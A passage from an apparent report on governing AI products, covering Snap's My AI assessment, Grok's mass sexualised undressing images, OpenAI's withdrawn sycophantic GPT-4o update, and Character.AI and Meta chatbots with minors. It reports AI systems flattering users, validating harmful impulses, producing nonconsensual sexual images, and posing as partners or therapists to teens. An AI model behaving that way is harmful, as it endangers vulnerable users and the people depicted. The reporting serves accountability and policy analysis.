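This version was much more detailed. Snap described step by step how long it kept each type of data and which data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It identified seven risks, rated the likelihood and severity of each, and explained how far its safeguards reduced them. It also listed the alternative safeguards it had rejected and why, which is the kind of information Selbst thinks regulators most need from developers.

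Snap now assessed teenagers separately, against all 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing services for children. It rated the risk that teenagers wouldn't understand how My AI used their data as high without safeguards and low with safeguards. The risk of unsuitable content, including advertisements, fell only from high to medium.

The app also changed, though less than the document did. In December 2023 Snap introduced a revised notice, one of its measures to discourage people from sharing sensitive information. By February 2024 parents could switch off My AI on a teenager's account. Snap also listed an age signal meant to make OpenAI's model answer teenagers appropriately, and controls to stop My AI from writing their essays. Some of this wasn't new, since by July 2023 Snap was already passing on whether a user was aged 13 to 17.

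In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version of Snap's assessment met the legal requirements and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The ICO examined whether Snap had assessed the risks but didn't judge whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap predicted that people would if anything be more cautious with My AI than with other online services. That seems doubtful for a chatbot designed as a friend, but the ICO made no finding on it. The ICO also didn't rule on whether Snap's wider use of My AI data was lawful, or whether Snap had broken the law by launching with a poor assessment.

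Stephen Almond, the ICO director who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). But other companies could find it reassuring, because Snap launched on time, fixed its assessment afterwards and paid no fine. Still, the ICO got a better assessment and some useful controls without going to court. It also made no finding that My AI had harmed anyone, so a large penalty would have been hard to justify.

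A proper assessment would probably have delayed the launch by weeks or a few months. Snap produced the fifth version of its assessment within 47 days of the preliminary notice, but it already had a working product and earlier drafts, so starting from nothing might have taken longer.

### Assessment duties for large platforms

X's duties come from laws about online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose to society, including illegal content, harm to minors and gender-based violence. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before releasing it. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 42 covers their reports. The European Commission's *Commission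 investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a duty to send the Commission an "ad hoc" risk report before deploying such a feature.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them. These duties took effect in March and July 2025. Platforms must also update their assessments before making a significant change, and the regulator, Ofcom, said it would check whether X had done so, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

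Both laws rely on the platform to recognise when a change is big enough, much as New York's law relies on employers to decide whether their hiring tools need an audit.

### Millions of images in nine days

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A new editing feature let them alter a picture with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", according to a wire report carried by LexisNexis. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

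The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, about 140 a minute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, looked at 11 days and also counted sexualised images of men and children. It used an AI tool to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, counted as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.

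The Center also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children in a sexualised way, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. If the sample was random, the true figure could easily be between 18,000 and 28,000, and mistakes by the AI tool could widen that range.

Neither total counts the people who were undressed without their consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center didn't look at users' instructions, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok had generated from scratch. Both organisations also worked from samples of Grok's public images, according to heise online's *Analyses*, so their totals exclude images made privately. Even on the lower estimate, though, the episode was enormous.

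On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. But in June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing.

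### Whether X assessed Grok

In a risk report published four months before the episode, X (2025) said that all its products went through safety checks before release and that it had a process for assessing features likely to have a critical impact. The report's description of the platform's features includes posts, live video and audio rooms, but not Grok.

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. The latest report covered the year to June 2025, so X could hardly have assessed December's editing feature, but Grok was already part of the platform. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered the protection of minors mostly in terms of their access to the platform. That approach would miss a child who has never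 used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

X may have written a separate assessment of Grok that it hasn't published, and the Commission is investigating whether it did. X could also argue that Grok is a different company's service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission hasn't yet ruled on that argument.

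In product governance terms, xAI is the manufacturer and X is the distributor. EU investment rules put duties on both roles. Ofcom is more constrained because its investigation doesn't include xAI and the scope of the Online Safety Act limits what it can examine, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law*.

An outside audit might have raised the question earlier. The DSA requires one every year, and the accountancy firm BDO examined X's compliance from August 2024 to June 2025. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) gives no view on ten provisions that the Commission was already investigating, including the main ones on assessing and reducing risk. BDO said it couldn't design proper tests without knowing the reasons for the Commission's case. This left the most relevant duties untested shortly before the episode, though it may be sound auditing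 practice. An auditor could at least list the features a platform has released and check that each has an assessment or a written reason for not needing one.

### The investigations in late 2026

Ofcom moved first, contacting X on 5 January 2026, giving it until 9 January to explain itself, and opening a formal investigation on 12 January. In February and March it planned to test X and Grok using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). The Commission opened its case on 26 January. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said it would determine whether X had treated people's rights as "collateral damage of its service", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

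Neither regulator had announced a breach over Grok by early December. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as undecided. Ofcom's case was still open on 14 October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content, such as intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had also found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proof of the user's age. This problem wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then dropped X's duties to children from the case without making any findings on them.

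The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

In principle, a missing assessment should be easier to prove than a harmful product, because the Commission can check whether X sent it a report before deployment without counting images. But the Commission must also show that the feature had a critical impact and that Grok belonged in X's assessment, and more than ten months have passed. X introduced its own restrictions within weeks, after public outrage and Ofcom's first contact, and several countries had banned Grok. The formal cases can't have contributed much to those changes, since Ofcom opened its case three days after the first restriction and the Commission opened its own almost two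 weeks after the second.

Recent cases against other platforms suggest that writing an assessment isn't enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual reports, but the risk stayed largely unchanged. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission also believes TikTok identified some dangers of its recommendation system but didn't analyse them properly. Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If they stand, the reports will have helped the regulator prove that the companies knew about the risks, but done little for users in the meantime.

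Ofcom is also beginning to investigate risk assessments themselves. In October it opened a case on whether Meta had met its risk assessment duties (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

### The person in the photograph

When a woman posts a holiday picture, a stranger may ask Grok to make an image of her undressed. She didn't choose the product, gets nothing from it and may not have an account on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that people made these images from ordinary photographs posted online.

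Product governance in finance offers little to a woman whose photo Grok is used to undress. AFM's example of the pensioner's partner who loses the home shows that regulators have noticed people who aren't party to the sale, but target markets and the other tools still mostly concern buyers. The first restriction on Grok, which limited editing to paying users, shows the difficulty. It reduced the number of people who could make the images, but a subscriber could still undress the same woman. She needed a limit on what the product would do, which X announced five days later.

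Reviews after release can also miss the woman pictured. The users who asked for these images mostly got what they wanted, so satisfaction scores and usage figures may have looked excellent. X or xAI could have found the problem by checking a random sample of the images each day. A sample of 1,000 would have let them estimate the sexualised share to within about three percentage points. Because the share was 41%, a less precise estimate would have been enough, and even a 1% threshold for triggering a review would have worked.

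The law covers people who aren't users, to varying degrees. Data protection law protects anyone whose data a company handles, and the seventh risk in Snap's final assessment was about people whom users mention to My AI. The DSA lists gender-based violence among the risks a platform must assess, whoever the victim is. The Online Safety Act mostly covers what users see, but platforms must also manage the risk that people use the service to commit serious offences. So X had legal reasons to consider the woman in the photograph, even though she wasn't its customer.

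In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or linked to them. Only eight had manipulated images still online. Others appeared on pages that promoted undressing apps beside their portraits, or in leftover search results. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU rules for acting only after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties also apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often abroad.

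The EU has since banned tools that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026 (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously. The ban does have one advantage over an assessment duty, because the regulator can look at what a tool produces without first deciding whether the company's paperwork was adequate. A ban makes most sense for a product like this one, which serves no legitimate interest. Most photo editing does serve legitimate interests, so someone still has to work out in advance which requests a general image tool should refuse.

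## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within five days. OpenAI reacted faster than the PPI lenders, which kept selling for years after the first warnings, but its tests before release had missed the problem. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within about a week. They describe a failed approval decision in more detail than most firms give, although OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

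### Why the update flattered people

The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users too readily, even when they are wrong or may come to harm. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

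OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and several reward signals score the answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

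Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter.

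OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People press a thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer. If the answer encourages someone to quit a job or stop seeing a friend, they may take weeks to regret it, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it to everyone.

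| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, using prepared questions | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Staff talked to the model and judged its manner | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

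None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the approval process. American Express had made a similar mistake with the cancelled applications for its store cards.

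OpenAI then had to decide whether to release an update that had good metrics but made some testers uneasy. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update at the time. The testers had complained about tone and style without identifying sycophancy, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But staff could have investigated this doubt with little effort by writing a few hundred conversations in which a user was mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and counting how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

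### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and feedback, while users complained about the flattery. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

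That is well within the ten business days that Australian law gives an issuer to review a product after a trigger. Unlike an insurer or fund manager, OpenAI could replace the product for every customer at once, but it couldn't undo advice that people had already followed. Although staff were monitoring the release, OpenAI mentions no threshold set in advance for withdrawing the update, so the decision depended on loud complaints and an obvious fault.

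The company then promised several changes to its approval process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' judgement.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

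OpenAI's first promise, to block a release because of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials look good, is the most important because it would have reversed the April decision. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide or how serious a tester's objection had to be, so a manager under pressure to release could still conclude that an objection wasn't serious enough.

### How an average hides a small group

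A better user trial of the same kind might not have helped, because an average can rise while an update badly harms a few people. Suppose a hypothetical update made 99.85% of users better off by 1 unit each and the other 0.15% worse off by 200 units each. The average would still rise by 0.9985 × 1 − 0.0015 × 200, or about 0.70 units. It would fall only if each harmed user lost more than about 666 units.

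A trial of 10,000 people would contain about 15 of the harmed users. If 80% of participants normally approve of ChatGPT's answers, chance alone can easily move that figure by 0.8 percentage points in either direction. Even if all 15 switched from approving to disapproving, the figure would fall by only 0.15 points. They might not disapprove at all, because someone whose delusion a flattering model has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up.

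A larger trial can detect smaller effects, but it exposes more people to them. If an update raised the share of users in crisis from 0.15% to 0.20%, a company would need about 110,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI has enough users for that trial, but about 55 more people would be in crisis by the end of it. Testing the model on difficult conversations beforehand puts nobody at risk, and all of those conversations can be about users in crisis, who are rare in an ordinary trial.

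People can reasonably disagree about whether a small gain for 9,985 people justifies a loss to 15. They might accept it if the 15 were mildly annoyed, but not if one of them might die. If the trade-off record had to report the two groups separately, the company would at least have to say whether the gain justified the loss, which it can avoid by reporting a single figure of +0.70.

### How many users may be in crisis

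The 0.15% in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of three problems. The table applies those rates to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 500 million | In a trial of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
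| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 15 |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added to get a total number of users. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have been in distress anyway and some may have got useful help from the chatbot. But they are probably the people for whom an over-agreeable chatbot is most dangerous, so the estimates give some idea of how many vulnerable people a sycophantic update could reach.

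The estimates are uncertain because rare events are hard to count. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of the users in crisis and 99% of the rest. It would find about 149 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 999 others, so about seven in eight flagged users would be false alarms. A company could still use the detector to notice a sudden rise in users in crisis, provided it didn't change the detector. OpenAI warns that its methods will evolve and that later figures may not be comparable.

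OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. The company estimated that the new version gave 65 to 80% fewer answers in sensitive conversations that fell short of OpenAI's standards. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, automated graders judged 92% of the new version's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the version released in August.

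The improvement is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller reduction in bad answers, between 39 and 52%, and agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. All these figures measure what the model wrote, so a post-deployment review would also need to examine what happened to the users.

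### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users lost a model they valued when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many had become attached to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it was known for its people-pleasing style.

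On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February, though developers could still use it in their own software. OpenAI (2026) said that users had asked for more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had used their feedback to shape the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users weren't satisfied and built their own versions.

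OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1% refers to all users, the share among subscribers must have been higher.

The figure is also close to the 0.15% who showed signs of suicidal planning, a group for whom OpenAI had retrained its main model. Treating the two groups differently is consistent, since losing a favourite chatbot is usually a much smaller harm than a suicide. But the comparison shows that "only 0.1%" is not a sufficient reason by itself. A trade-off record would also have to include what those users stood to lose and what they could use instead.

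The two groups may overlap. A lonely user might value GPT-4o because it was always warm, and that warmth might also keep the user away from friends. In the clinicians' comparison, GPT-5 gave 42% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance. By that standard, the change protected such users, including some who had asked OpenAI not to make it. The personality settings are a sensible compromise for someone who wants a friendlier tone, but the people most at risk from a very warm chatbot may be the most likely to turn the warmth up.

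### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

People who say ChatGPT harmed them, and families of people who died, have sued OpenAI over much more than the five days in April. In the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, a judge grouped 12 cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and paused them until the court system assigned a trial judge. The petition that led to the order described GPT-4o's sycophancy, its memory for intimate details and its human-like manner as design defects that made users dependent. Other users had asked OpenAI to bring back some of these qualities.

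*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that four more private suits reached the San Francisco court the same day. Florida had already sued, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't, and treat sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the private plaintiffs, expects its new cases to join the group in San Francisco.

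No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of the deaths. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge allowed the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself to continue its case while a state court hears one brought by the mother's estate (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). OpenAI disputes that its product was to blame. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

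In its April review, OpenAI compared the update with the previous version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced and then restored. If the plaintiffs in the lawsuits are right, the earlier versions were dangerous too. A company that compares each update only with the previous version can notice a sudden change but will miss a fault that both versions share. It also needs a fixed standard, such as a minimum score on conversations with users who seem delusional.

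The cases may also discourage other companies from being as open as OpenAI was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that testers had doubts and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and plaintiffs can use both admissions. In their October suits, the states already cite OpenAI's admissions about a separate incident involving its autonomous agents. New York employers had a similar reason not to publish bad audit results. If every developer had to write such accounts and give them to a regulator, the candid companies would at least not be the only ones with accounts to hand over in court.

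### When an update should reopen the record

A trade-off record describes a product at one moment, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch. Its successors changed just as quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 had left ChatGPT by 11 March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5 appeared. A record written for GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would soon have described a version that nobody was using, even though the model was still called GPT-4o.

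A small change in training can have a large effect on behaviour, so the number of updates is a poor guide to when a company should revisit its record. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but afterwards concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The episode suggests several better triggers.

| Event | What happened with GPT-4o | Possible review trigger |
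|---|---|---|
| A change in training | OpenAI added users' ratings as a reward signal | Any new reward signal, or a large change in the weight of an existing one |
| Several changes at once | Each looked beneficial alone | The combined model does worse than the current one on any test for a vulnerable group |
| Doubts among testers | Some said the model felt off | Any objection that nobody has investigated |
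| A new use | More people sought deeply personal advice | Such conversations pass a share set in advance |
| Results after release | Users complained of flattery | Complaints or signs of emotional reliance rise by a set amount |
| Removal of a model | Attached users protested | A group that relies on the model has no close substitute |

The new use matters because it can arise without an update. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus at the time. In effect, the target market had changed while the company was focused on other things. An insurer would see a similar change in its claims, but a chatbot developer has to look for it in conversations, which raises privacy questions that the insurer mostly avoids.

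Requiring a new 40-page assessment for every adjustment would also produce compliance only on paper, because staff would soon copy the previous assessment. It would take much less work to run a short automated test for each update and do a full review only when a result crosses a limit. A single record for the whole product would then list the groups at risk, the tests for each group and the worst acceptable result. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

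OpenAI's January 2026 announcement that it would retire GPT-4o reads a little like a public trade-off record. The company identified the users who would lose out, gave their share of all users and described what it had built to replace the model. It didn't mention the people GPT-4o may have harmed, although it already faced several lawsuits over the model, so readers can't tell whether safety played any part in the decision.

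In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. Many users will welcome both changes. But a model that refuses and lectures less may also challenge delusional users less, and OpenAI didn't say how it would weigh that risk against the benefits.

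## Companion chatbots and minors

An age limit is about the simplest target market rule a chatbot company can adopt, because age alone determines who is excluded. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, after two teenage users had died. Meta's staff approved more than 200 pages of written standards for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, even though the standards allowed romantic conversation with children.

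### Character.AI's age limits

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Users talk to characters that they or others have created, including celebrities and cartoon animals. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the company, describes in detail how the company handled users' ages, though much of the account is allegation.

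The complaint quotes Shazeer in a January 2023 interview saying it was fun to let people use the product "however they want", which is roughly the opposite of defining a target market. In the same interview he predicted that the product would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people, so he had at least one vulnerable group in mind. Kentucky also alleges that the founders launched without finishing safety work they had endorsed seven months earlier in a research paper on Google's chatbot LaMDA.

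The company's terms set a minimum age of 13 in the United States, but app stores listed different ages. One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's store rated the app 12+ when her son downloaded it in 2023. The rating rose to 17+ only around July 2024, according to a lawsuit described in Sportskeeda's *What does Character.AI do?* The company still ran a version for younger teenagers for more than a year after that, despite the higher rating.

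Character.AI added restrictions for minors several times, but most of them depended on users giving their real age.

| Date | Restriction | How a minor could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Minors get a model less likely to produce suggestive content | Enter a false birthdate |
| December 2024 | Minors can use only characters that staff have reviewed | Enter a false birthdate |
| March 2025 | Parents can see how long a teenager spends with each character | Change the email address on the account, or open a new one |
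| November 2025 | Minors can't hold open-ended chats | Enter a false birthdate, according to Kentucky |

### The deaths of two teenagers

Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a romantic partner and as a psychotherapist. Juliana's parents sued in September 2025.

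The company settled these and other families' cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). As a result, no trial established whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

The company's own chat records contained signs of danger before it was sued. The complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that Juliana mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. A rule that triggered a review when a user repeatedly mentioned suicide would have flagged her chats long before the fifty-fifth mention. The company announced safety changes, including a pop-up directing people to a crisis line, on the day Garcia sued, almost a year after Juliana's death.

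### Whether the ban kept minors out

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered that limit, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The company said that regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Citing this concern was better than promising stronger filters, because it recognised that the format itself might be harmful. But Futurism noted that the company didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research, so parents couldn't see what evidence it had weighed.

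SiliconANGLE put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users. The share was similar in the company's records from March 2025, where 2.1 million of 21.6 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. The true share was probably higher, since some children lie about their age.

The public evidence shows that minors could get around the ban, but not how many did. Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that a false birthdate still worked. In a report broadcast on 7 December 2025, *60 Minutes* researchers got in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide help message, though they may have done this before the ban took effect. In October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general argued in a court notice that the ban covered only users the company correctly identified as minors, and that people could circumvent it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the notice in detail.

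They also objected that the ban left out Stories, a feature in which users set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes involved explicit relationships and violence.

A regulator could cheaply measure how often minors get past an age check by using mystery shoppers, as the FSA did for PPI. Suppose 100 adult testers open accounts, claim to be 18 and then chat as a typical 14-year-old might. If 60 of them still have open-ended chat after two weeks, the age check is stopping fewer than half. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the check was improving.

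The ban also meant that lonely teenagers who gave their real age lost chats that might have helped them, while those who lied may have kept access. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for children, thinks the app may help with loneliness, although it considers the evidence shaky.

### What age checks cost everyone else

Character.AI said it would combine its own age-prediction model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. At first it judged age partly by the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This is a rough guide, because an adult who likes cartoon characters could look like a child, and a 14-year-old who chooses romantic characters, and who may be exactly the kind of user the ban was meant for, could look like an adult.

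To illustrate how many adults an age check might flag, suppose an app has 17 million adult users and 3 million under 18, of whom 2 million give their real age. The company runs its model on the 18 million people who say they are adults.

| Setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 80% of the minors and 5% of the adults | 800,000 | 200,000 | 850,000 |
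| Lenient: flags 50% of the minors and 1% of the adults | 500,000 | 500,000 | 170,000 |

The strict setting identifies 300,000 more minors but also flags 680,000 more adults, who must then prove their age or lose the service. Some have no suitable document, and others won't want to link their identity to a private conversation. Neither setting is obviously right. A company that chooses the lenient setting to keep its customers should have to record that it accepted another 300,000 minors on the service.

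Adults whom the model classifies correctly also lose some privacy, because the company has to analyse their activity to estimate their age. For a companion app, that can mean analysing very intimate conversations. The information may also outlast the company that collected it, as Character.AI's users found out within a year.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential legal liabilities. Two days later, the attorneys general told the court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet, including age checks that didn't rely only on declared birthdates, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists. They pointed out that the under-18 ban was voluntary and that a buyer could drop it.

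The company then planned an auction that would include users' chats. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the initial bid of $10 million came from a firm incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. The proposed agreement set no limits on how the buyer could use the data, which included risk scores the company had assigned to some users. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General warned in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) that the buyer could also resell the data.

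On 2 December the company announced that the same firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the platform running and will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts improves on the first proposal, but it has the same weakness as the ban. The attorneys general think the company likely misclassified a significant amount of under-18 data as adult data between 2022 and 2025. If a 14-year-old claimed to be 19, her chats would presumably go to the buyer. The buyer might also get the chats of someone who was 15 in 2023 and has since turned 18, because the announcement refers to "under-18 users", not to chats that people wrote as children.

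The company also said that the buyer was committed to high safety standards, but it didn't say whether the buyer had to keep the ban. A financial product's target market would mean little if it lapsed whenever another company took over the product. A court approving a sale could prevent such a lapse by making the age limit and the checks that enforce it conditions of approval.

### The standards Meta approved

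Meta had a detailed written account of what its chatbots could do with children, which Character.AI seems to have lacked. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on 14 August. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

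The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The company had therefore considered age when it wrote the standards, though few people outside it would defend the limit it chose.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children. A spokesman said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Several departments had already approved the document, and more approvals wouldn't have helped whether or not he was right about the policies. If he was right, the departments approved a document that contradicted the policies, perhaps because nobody checked every example in more than 200 pages,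 just as Snap's staff apparently missed a line accepting a high risk to teenagers. If he was wrong, the approvers read the examples and thought they were acceptable.

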